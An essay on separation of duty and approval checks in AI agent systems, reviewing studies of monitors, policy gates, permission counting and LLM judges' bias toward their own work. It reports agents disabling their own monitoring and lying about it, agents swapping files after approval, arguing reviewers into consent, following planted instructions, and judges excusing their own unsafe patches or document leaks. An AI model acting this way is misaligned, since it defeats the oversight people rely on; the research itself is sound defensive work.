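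A thief might also copy a token, so a second standard, DPoP (RFC 9449), ties the token to a secret key. In this design, the program around the model holds the key and never exposes it to the model. DPoP protects the type of request and the address it goes to, but not the contents. It would not detect that somebody had changed $4,900 to $9,400, so the surrounding program has to finalize the whole request before authorization and then send exactly that version. AAuth, a newer proposal, covers agents more directly, with an identity for each instance, tool permissions and audit records. It was still unfinished, at its ninth draft, when Silverlock described it.

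### Answering for an action one never saw

A perfect token shows that Ann authorized the agent, not that she knew what it did. If a forged invoice deceives the agent at three in the morning and it prepares a false voucher in her name, it seems unfair to hold her responsible. Farrag and Saber connect this worry to Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of their examples is the coding tool Cursor. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but one of its products can evaluate and approve low-risk changes itself.

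Putting Ann in $R(\text{prepare})$ stops her from approving V1 and has no other effect on her, so attribution for a separation rule isn't blame. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) draw a related distinction between endorsing a change and being accountable for it, since a team can be accountable for code that no person clearly approved.

This reply is a problem if the company wants deterrence, because two names on a voucher discourage fraud only if the people named can face consequences. It is fairer to hold each person responsible for the part they controlled. Ann would answer for what she requested, Dana for the instructions and permissions she chose, and Bob for whether he read what he approved. The history therefore has to record why each person is in the set.

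Even Bob may be less responsible than his approval suggests. A company that sends him three hundred vouchers an hour has little right to blame him for missing a bad one. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, argues that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. It suggests keeping each change small enough for one reviewer to read, and adding a second reviewer when the agent has made an ethically significant choice.

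### When nobody is free to approve

The other objection is practical. If Ann requests V1 from an agent that Bob configured and Dana operates, none of the three people who may approve vouchers can approve V1, because all of them are behind its preparation. If Dana owns every agent in the company, no two agents can handle different steps of the same payment, however many employees there are. If the company also counted the director who bought the software, any two steps taken by agents would conflict.

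Often the simplest solution is for a person to take one of the steps. Dana's agents can prepare every voucher in the company if Bob approves them himself. The company might also use substitution of attribution, where Carol reads the invoice and takes over Ann's request, though the voucher would still result from Dana's instructions.

At least for owners and operators, it is better to count only people who could have changed the outcome of the step on their own. A requester usually could, and so could an owner who can edit the agent's instructions without review. If two colleagues have to sign every edit, the owner can't steer both steps alone, and the company can reasonably leave her out of both sets. The overlap rule then amounts to Kuhn's safety condition, that no single user should be able to complete the task. But the company has to know what its people can actually do. In September,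 for example, Manji's team had an approval rule for administrators, but anybody with his login, including his agents, could switch it off.

Some organizations will still need exceptions. During an urgent security repair at the end of September, Manji's team suspended its rule for individual merges and logged the emergency. Seventeen changes went through without prior approval, including one similar merge the day before. The team later approved 13 of them but never approved the other four.

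## Approval and separation inside AI agent systems

An approval setting adds a second party only if the first party has no other way to get the same result. Manji's team had a rule that its own agents could switch off, and the rule added no second party while it was off. Chen and colleagues designed AuthorityLens to find out how much joint participation a system actually requires. It identifies which participants can bring about each result, regardless of what the settings are called.

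### Who has to take part

Chen and colleagues call a group a *minimal sufficient coalition* if it can bring about an outcome, but only with all of its members. They illustrate the idea with three versions of a bank that owes a client compensation. The outcome is the money reaching the client's account.

| Bank | What the case handler may do | Minimal sufficient coalition | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
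| A | Nothing involving payments | None | The bank can't pay |
| B | Pay directly | {case handler} | 1 |
| C | Request a payment, which a payment reviewer must approve | {case handler, payment reviewer} | 2 |

Bank B can do something that bank A can't. Bank C can do exactly what bank B can, but nobody there can do it alone.

An outcome may have several minimal sufficient coalitions. If $\mathcal{H}(x)$ is the collection of them for outcome $x$, the number of parties that $x$ requires is the size of the smallest:

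$$m(x) = \min_{S \in \mathcal{H}(x)} |S|.$$

The smallest one matters because a single unguarded route is enough. If the voucher company had a form for urgent payments that skipped approval, one person could pay V1 alone, however carefully Bob examined the ordinary vouchers.

AuthorityLens describes a whole system with two numbers: the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about, and the average of $m(x)$ over those outcomes. An average of 1 means that, for each outcome the system can bring about, at least one party can bring it about alone.

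### Thirteen configurations of three coding tools

Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file, and tested them on Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They counted each operating mode as a separate configuration, for a total of 13. Codex has three modes. In Ask, the user approves the actions that need review. In Auto, a language model called the Guardian approves them, and in Full Access nobody does. Gemini's modes differ in how often the user must confirm an action, and each can run with or without an additional reviewing model.

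| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Need two or more parties | Average parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 279 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 473 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 541 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 7 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 541 | 1.993 |

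Codex can reach only two more outcomes in Full Access mode, far fewer than the name suggests. The main change is that it no longer needs anyone's agreement for the 279 outcomes that used to require a second party. A company that switched to Full Access to save time would be moving from bank C to bank B.

OpenCode's two modes, Plan and Build, are identical by this measure. Plan mode restricts the main agent's ordinary file editor, but every outcome possible in Build mode is still possible and still requires only one party. Gemini's Plan mode, by contrast, cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. Gemini's remaining mode, Auto-edit, requires the user's confirmation for 382 outcomes.

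In Gemini's Default mode with model review, 473 outcomes need three parties: the assistant, the user and the reviewing model. Many companies have a less strict rule for paying a bill, though the count of three includes the reviewing model as a full party.

If the researchers missed a route to an outcome they counted as possible, that outcome needs either the number of parties they reported or fewer. The averages could be too high or too low, because a missed route might also make another outcome possible, one that might need several parties. The averages also give every outcome equal weight, so a tool that guarded five hundred trivial files but left the credentials unprotected would score well.

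### Another agent or another check

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects. Suppose agent A can pay vouchers by itself:

| Change | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | {A} | 1 |
| Add agent B with the same permissions | {A} and {B} | 1 |
| Require agent R to approve A's payments | {A, R} | 2 |

Agent B is an example of authority replication. The company now has two agents that can each make payments alone, which increases its risk. Agent R is an example of authority separation.

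To measure the difference, Chen and colleagues score how much authority each principal has. For each outcome, a principal gets one divided by the size of the smallest coalition it belongs to, or zero if it belongs to none, and the score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In Codex's Ask mode, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so its score is

$$\frac{318 \times 1 + 279 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{599} \approx 0.764.$$

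An agent that the assistant starts also scores 0.764, and the assistant's own score does not change. Starting ten such agents would add ten parties that could each bring about the 318 outcomes alone, and none would count as a check on the others. In OpenCode, even the helper meant for exploring code has the same score as the main agent. Replication can be partial, as with Gemini's Investigator, which can bring about only some of the outcomes that involve reading.

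Requiring a reviewer lowers the assistant's score. When Gemini's Yolo mode runs with model review, the assistant's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468 because it needs the reviewer for nearly everything.

The same agent can be a check for some outcomes and a replica for others. In Auto mode, 279 outcomes require the agreement of Codex's Guardian, but Guardian can bring about 134 others by itself. Companies should probably avoid combining these roles, since a reviewer needs permission to approve or refuse but seldom needs permission to act.

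Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count each reviewer as a separate principal "regardless of its independence or diligence". Codex's Ask and Auto modes therefore get the same average, 1.467, although a person reviews in one and a language model in the other. Neither average would change if the reviewer approved everything.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, use a similar count and state what it assumes. In their example, an attacker wants a valid authorization for a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. They call the number of signers the attacker would have to compromise the *authority cut*. It is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires any two of three signers. Signers are credential holders, who need not correspond one-to-one with agents, and the count is valid only if a different party controls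 each credential. If one agent holds two of the three keys, the attacker needs to compromise only that agent.

Even if two copies of one model have separate keys, the same misleading message could persuade both to sign. The attacker would then have met the two-signature rule with one message. The formula would still give two, since it assumes that honest signers don't endorse unsupported claims.

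In Zhu and colleagues' tests, agents running on two different models requested the protected action in more than half of the trials where the authorization was invalid. The software that checked the signatures blocked all of these requests. But in a separate test, a false claim could pass if it had enough signatures from compromised signers, because valid signatures don't show that a claim is true.

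### How often people refuse

In manual mode, Claude Code asks its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Most of the requests are harmless and should be approved, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users are evidently willing to object to some things, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval.

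Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

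Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product while making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

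Even if the 13.6% is too pessimistic, the decline over a session suggests that any approval step people face all day may become less reliable. Bob's review is more useful to a company if it sends him only the five largest vouchers instead of all three hundred.

Three features of auto mode address problems that come up when agents approve agents:

- **The classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations.** It sees the user's messages and the actions that the agent wants to take, so the agent can't argue it into approving.
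- **It checks work that one agent hands to another.** The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task that no person wanted would look fully authorized from then on.
- **It limits retries.** After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to a person, or ends the session if nobody is there. This makes it harder to keep asking until a reviewer says yes.

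Whether a model evaluates another copy's work fairly is a separate question that depends on how the model responds to its own output.

### Approvals that fit one action

A company could simply instruct an agent to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to three models from different developers, and together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Jing concluded that the approval has to happen outside the model, and built a system with four roles:

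1. A *planner* drafts an action.
2. A *policy gate* allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the gate treats that as a refusal.
3. An *executor* checks the approval again and carries out the action.
4. An *auditor* reviews the log on a schedule.

The arrangement resembles one in imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Jing's gate is a fixed program. The agent can submit an action to it as a form that names the operation and gives exact file locations, so the gate does not have to interpret free text.

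In the first version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. An agent could get approval for a script and then change it before the executor ran it. The voucher company has the same problem if Ann can raise the amount on V1 after Bob approves it. Jing solved this by having the gate record a digest of the file's exact bytes. The executor computes the digest again just before running the file and stops if the two differ. In tests of tampering after approval, the system blocked 90.3% of cases, up from 61.3%.

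The digest doesn't prevent anyone from using an approval twice, because a script that pays a supplier will still match it if the script is run again next week. Jing therefore made each approval valid for one use, which raised the share of blocked reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%. Both protections are needed, because a single-use approval alone would still let an agent swap the file before the first use.

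Jing found both flaws by attempting the attacks. In the ordinary results, the reusable approval had looked like another passed test.

#### How much the roles contributed

The main test used 117 attempts to get a forbidden action past the checks:

| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| A gate that examines the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The four roles, with approvals tied to file contents | 30.8% |
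| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A *sandbox* restricts which files a program can change, regardless of what anyone has approved. It stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the four roles, although it isn't a second party. It applies least privilege by limiting what the agent can do alone, while the roles require someone or something else to agree.

These figures count every action that the gate referred to a person as if the person had approved it. Jing chose this method because an agent working without supervision might answer its own request. A careful human reviewer would lower the figures.

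The full system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). These refusals also came from the sandbox, since the gate wrongly refused none of the tasks. The two had different lists of folders where the agent could write, so the sandbox blocked some work that the gate had just approved.

Jing calculated the 7.7% partly from a simulation of the sandbox's behavior. In a check against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) succeeded. The attacks that succeeded were not the ones the simulation had predicted, so the close match between the two rates is less reassuring than it looks.

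#### A log that loses records

The auditor and any rule based on who did what earlier both depend on the log. Jing's log recorded every action when actions came one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. No error message appeared, so a separation rule could have been working from an incomplete history without anyone knowing. Jing eliminated the losses by making the programs take turns, but each write then took about four and a half times as long.

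Searching the log also became slow as it grew, as Crampton had expected of systems that search their whole history. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing cut this to less than one millisecond by searching backward from the newest entry, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

Jing worked alone and tested the system on one Windows computer. Jing assumed that an attacker could control the agent but couldn't change the gate, its rules or the log. That assumption needs enforcing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that two agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, and that one had falsely denied it. Jing also left out collusion between agents, so the results show how well the system restrains one hostile agent but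 provide little evidence about two that cooperate.

### Building a program and running it

*L3M*, the framework from researchers at Amazon, divides work between agents by giving them different permissions. Agents often write programs and then run them, so a planted instruction that reaches one agent can become running code without anyone else's involvement. *L3M* can split the job like this:

| Stage | Who does it | What it can read | Network access |
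|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | Public lists of the software the program needs | Yes |
| Build | Builder | The source code | No |
| Run | Runner | The finished program | No |

The builder has no permission to run the program it builds, and the runner can't change the program and may write only to a new output folder. If somebody plants an instruction in what the builder reads, the builder may produce a harmful program, but the program doesn't run until the agent supervising both passes it to the runner. The compiler can execute some code, so the build stage still needs its own sandbox.

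The runner receives the program by its digest, which guarantees that the runner executes exactly what the supervising agent handed over, but not that anyone examined the program first. If the supervising agent passes on whatever it receives, the planted instruction gets through, just as a false voucher does when Bob signs everything.

People can approve content in a similar way. If an agent has edited a file of build instructions, a person has to approve the file with a command that agents can't use before an agent may run it. The approval is a digest of the bytes the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

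Besides stopping agents from granting themselves permissions, *L3M* limits the permissions they can pass on. When one agent starts another, the new agent can't have more permissions than its parent, and the software refuses any request that exceeds this limit. The developers proved these properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs cover individual checks in the code and the grants that agents can issue, but not permissions that a person adds later. In Chen and colleagues' terms, an agent can still replicate its authority but can't increase it.

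The ban on self-granting applies everywhere in *L3M*, but the split between builder and runner is optional. By default, new agents can't run the programs they build, but *L3M* doesn't stop a careless administrator from giving one agent permission to do both.

#### Reading secrets and sending messages

The same approach can separate reading private data from sending data out. One agent reads a company's private source code and has no network access. Another can search the web but can't see the code. The first agent asks the second for information, such as recent research on a method, and gets back a summary.

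If the questions are padded to a fixed total length of $k$ bytes, they can carry at most $8k$ bits of information about the code. With 200 bytes, no more than 1,600 bits can leak, however many websites the second agent visits. An agent with both permissions could leak the whole codebase. The limit holds only if the agents have no other way to signal each other, such as the timing of their messages. *L3M* doesn't yet enforce the limit.

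#### When the reviewer changes its mind

*L3M* has a second model give a verdict on actions that nobody can undo and that no permission limits in advance. The agent can then go ahead if the verdict is favorable, choose a safer method, withdraw the request, or defend it. If the two models still disagree after the defense, a person decides.

The developers tried this on 37 programming tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The reviewer checked only the commands that the agent proposed to run in a shell, the text interface to the operating system. It eventually accepted about 90% of them. The agent switched to a safer method in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in about 2%, and only 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. The review process increased the number of model calls by roughly 85% and made no clear difference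 to how many tasks the agent completed.

People who see 2.4% of the commands may well read them more carefully than people who see all of them. However, the reviewer objected to about a third of the commands at first, then gave way about nine times in ten when the agent defended its request. The agent may have supplied context that the reviewer lacked, or it may have talked the reviewer out of a sound objection. The published figures don't distinguish between the two. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from its own classifier to avoid the second.

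## Whether a model judges its own work fairly

The agent and the reviewer in the *L3M* trial were different models. A company may find it simpler to use one model for both jobs, either by having the agent check its own work or by passing the work to a second instance of the same model. This could still catch errors, but only if the model judges its own work about as well as it judges work from other sources.

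Suppose a model has prepared voucher V1. If it has to choose between V1 and another model's equally good voucher, it may tend to pick V1, which is called *self-preference*. It may also rate the same voucher more favorably when it is presented as the model's own earlier work, which is called *self-attribution bias*. Even if the model doesn't favor its own work, it may fail to notice that it entered $9,400 for a $4,900 invoice. A model can have any of these problems without the others, and they need different remedies.

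Self-preference matters least to separation of duty, because an approver seldom has to choose between two vouchers. But researchers have studied it most, and their disputes about how to measure it affect how much to trust the other results.

### Preferring one's own answer

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) traces the concern that models favor their own work to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tested language models as judges of other models' answers and reported that the judges favored answers like their own. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested that models do this because they recognize their own work. They found that models could recognize their own summaries of news articles, and that models that were better at this favored their own summaries more strongly.

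The judges may have been right, however, because a strong model that picks its own answer over a weak model's is usually picking the better one. To separate bias from good judgment, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair without names and in both orders.

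The stronger models favored their own answers more, and they were usually right to do so. On math problems where only one of the two answers was right, the best performer, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct 97% of the time when it picked its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose a model compares its own answer with another on 1,000 problems where exactly one of the two is right. Its own answer is right on 960 problems, and it picks that answer every time. Its own answer is wrong on the other 40, but it still picks that answer on 34 of them. About 97% of its choices in its own favor are correct (960 of 994), yet it recognizes the better answer in only 6 of the 40 cases where it made a mistake. That is good enough for ranking answers but not for checking a company's vouchers, because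 the approver is there to catch mistakes like those 40.

#### Bias or a hard question?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even the errors in this direction exaggerate the bias. If a model got a problem wrong, the problem was probably hard for it, so it may judge all answers to that problem badly, whoever wrote them. They therefore added a control. The judge compares a better answer with its own worse one, and then compares the same better answer with another model's worse one. If $s(a)$ is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer $a$, the self-preference is

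$$s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer}).$$

They applied this to reruns of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and of Chen, Wei and colleagues. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
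| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, and only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The last row comes from one of Panickssery's original tests. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries fairly often, but it voted for other models' worse summaries even more often, so that test no longer shows self-preference. Several large models still showed a clear bias, although some samples were small. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged only twenty math problems.

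The control comparison matters more for choosing a remedy than for assessing the risk. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own worse math answers about 54% of the time and for other models' about 34% of the time. Having it check another model's work would remove that 20-point difference. It would still vote for the wrong answer about 34% of the time without any favoritism, and an approver who is confused in this way also lets bad vouchers through.

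The control also casts doubt on the proposal that judges should reason at length before deciding. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less when they did so. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their control, the results were inconsistent, and the Qwen models seemed to favor themselves more after reasoning.

#### Equally good answers

Another approach is to compare only answers of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two models score twenty other models' answers to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. They paired answers whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and another model's in some pairs, and between two other models' answers in the rest, which served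 as a baseline.

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Two other models had judged the answers in each pair to be equal, and those judgments may have their own biases. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the pairing about 80% of the time. Even allowing for that, self-preference seems to vary by model, so a company would have to test the one it plans to use.

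*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a task closer to office work, grading plans for which software tools to call, with what inputs and in what order. Five models wrote the plans and six models graded them, with a fixed program as the reference. GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded plans. It didn't generally overrate its own, but when grading the order of the calls, it overrated its own plans by 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for other models' plans.

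This exception is awkward for a company that wants an approver to notice skipped or misplaced steps. However, the program marks an order as wrong even when two calls could safely swap places, so GPT-5.4 may have been right about some of those orders. Verma and colleagues found the pattern after the fact and did not run an experiment to isolate its cause.

### Yes-or-no questions about one answer

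An approver normally sees one voucher and decides whether it meets certain criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges read a single answer and decided whether it met one requirement that a program could verify, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test.

For each of twelve models, they calculated

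$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the model passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple instructions such as the one about commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so. The software tests produced much larger differences:

| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
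| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's large ratio may overstate its bias toward its own work, because it was the most accurate judge. If it almost never passed other models' failures, even a modest rate of passing its own would produce a large ratio. Its failures were probably also harder to spot, since a good programmer's bugs tend to be subtle.

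Pombal and colleagues tested the second explanation by grouping programs that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to assess and comparing only programs in the same group. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with data. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain more of its result.

Nobody told the judges whose answers they were reading, and they had no rival answer for comparison. They may have recognized their own style, and Pombal and colleagues found that models that were better at recognizing their own answers tended to be more biased. But a simpler explanation doesn't require recognition. If GPT-5 wrote a program that fails on an empty list because it reasoned wrongly about empty lists, it may well reason the same way when it reads the program. It would then miss its own bugs more often than another model's,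 without favoring itself in the ordinary sense. This explanation is worse for a company because hiding the author's name would not fix the problem.

A majority vote of five models from different developers reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Self-preference was also much weaker when the same judges assessed answers against criteria than when they compared two answers directly.

### The same action, shown as the model's own

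All of these experiments compare a model's work with someone else's, so differences in the work could explain any difference in the verdicts. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the action fixed and changing only where it appears in the conversation.

A conversation with a language model consists of turns, which alternate between the user and the model. Suppose a model has written a *patch*, a proposed change to some code. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of it in one of three ways:

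- **In a new conversation.** The user's turn contains the patch and asks the model to rate it.
- **As an earlier turn.** The patch appears as something the model has already written, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **In the same turn.** The user asks the model to write a patch and rate it in one reply.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

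| Task | What the model rates |
|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs | Whether the patch is correct |
| Fixing bugs in code that contains planted instructions to do something unsafe | How risky the patch is, and whether to approve it |
| Using a computer in 200 situations such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings | How risky the action is |
| Handling company email under threat of replacement, with a chance to leak documents | How risky the action is |

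#### What changed

For the first task, running the software's own tests established which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a statistic called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take one working patch and one broken patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the working patch has the higher rating, with ties counting as half:

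$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{good}} > r_{\text{bad}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{good}} = r_{\text{bad}}).$$

A judge that always rates working patches higher scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

The model's AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the reply that contained it. This means it rated a broken patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a new conversation, and in 8 to 11 of 100 when the patch appeared as its own. The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, the company could have corrected for it by requiring a higher score.

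The results with planted instructions were more worrying. Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions and written unsafe code. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

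Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something acts as a commitment, much as people defend choices they have already made, but they did not establish the mechanism.

#### Why ordinary tests miss it

The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patch as the judge's earlier turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The wording of the question or its place in the conversation is therefore unlikely to explain all of the bias.

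Developers can miss this problem because they usually test a checker on a fixed collection of examples written by people or other models. A checker could score 0.99 on that collection and do noticeably worse on its own work, which is what it would see in use. Developers also have a reason to add the checking question to the end of the agent's conversation despite the risk. This takes less computation than starting a new conversation, because the computer can reuse much of its earlier processing.

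The AUROC figures cover only the bug-fixing task, and not every model showed the bias on every task. When the models judged essays they had not written, seven of the ten were harsher on average if the essay was presented as their own. The conversations were short, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents that work for hours may behave differently. Still, the experiment is good evidence against the weakest candidate for a second party, which is the same model told to change roles within one conversation.

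The failure resembles collusion because one part of a system approves another part's harmful work, but it can happen without anyone planning it. An auditor who finds that an agent approved its own unsafe code therefore can't conclude that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Nor can a company rule out the problem by showing that its model is honest.

### Telling the model who did the work

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote an unsafe patch changed its risk rating. In a new conversation, the user said the patch was the model's own, said it was another model's, or named no author. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The large shifts appeared only when the patch was already in the conversation as the model's own earlier output.

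Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that labels do affect how LLM judges score work (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). To avoid material with a recognizable writing style, they gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and asked each to select the 20 most useful for a single story. The models then scored their own and one another's selections on four seven-point scales.

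Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores when the selections had no labels. But this apparent self-preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Some models had rated their own selections highly because they were good, and most other judges had rated them highly too.

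Then they added labels, some true and some false. Calling a selection "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its average score by 0.43 points. Which model had actually made the selection had no significant effect. Six models both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

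The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On a seven-point scale, 0.43 points is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a ten-point scale is about 5%. Khullar and colleagues treated half-point differences as small compared with the shifts they found for earlier turns. The studies also used different material. Unsafe code has a definite fault that a judge can find, whereas the tellability of a story is partly a matter of taste, so a label may influence its rating more.

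A label doesn't always help the supposed author, either. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered the scores for feasibility. Other kinds of label may have no effect. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two models review research papers with the authors' names removed, or with affiliations to famous or obscure institutions. The affiliations changed neither the scores nor the number of errors the models found.

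### Errors that the author cannot see

A model can judge its own work impartially and still miss mistakes. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. According to Park and Choi's summary, self-correction did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. This weakens the case for methods in which a model criticizes and revises its work until it judges the work good enough, since each round depends on a judgment that may be no better than the original answer.

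According to Khullar and colleagues, Tsui and colleagues found in 2025 that models corrected errors from an outside source but failed to correct identical errors in their own output. Tsui and colleagues called this a "self-correction blind spot". If the errors are identical, the model can fix them, and moving the work out of its own turn might be enough to make it do so.

But models also miss many errors in work they had no part in. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 research papers, such as a figure in the introduction that contradicted the results, and verified that each was detectable. Two models found 12.1% of them when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the text. A company can give reviewers such instructions regardless of who wrote the work. The models also gave scores of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Both models'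 training ended before September 2025, so current models may do better.

Instructions don't help a model judge its work if it can't see the evidence it needs. Park and Choi ran an agent that repeatedly changed a piece of work, while simulated users whom the agent couldn't reach measured whether each change helped. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. When the system used the agent's verdicts to decide which changes to keep, it accepted every change, and its result fell 19% below the best it had reached.

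A separate judge with access to the full work, the changes and its own past verdicts did little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a different task, where anybody could verify success from the work, the same judge accepted no false improvements. The study was a small pilot with one agent, but the contrast is plausible. An approver can't determine from voucher V1 whether the forty chairs arrived, even if it reads the voucher fairly.

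### Setting up a checker

The remedies build on one another. If the company uses one model to prepare and check its vouchers, each change removes some of the problem:

| What the company does | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a new conversation for the check | Leniency toward the model's own earlier turn | Effects of labels, recognizable style, shared misreadings |
| Also hides who prepared the voucher | Effects of labels such as "your own" | Recognizable style, shared misreadings |
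| Also has the checker work out the answer afresh, and compares the two with a fixed program | Any favoritism in the judgment | Shared misreadings |

Running the check in a new conversation probably matters most. In the bug-fixing test, the AUROC was 0.99 with a new conversation and 0.89 or 0.92 without one. This works only if the company doesn't paste the old conversation into the new one, though the checker still needs to see the invoice.

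A voucher's author is easy to hide because a voucher contains little more than a supplier, an amount and an account, whereas an essay's style may reveal who wrote it. In this respect vouchers are like the story selections, where self-preference disappeared in blind judging. Hiding the author's name from the checker doesn't interfere with separation of duty, because the access-control software can still read it.

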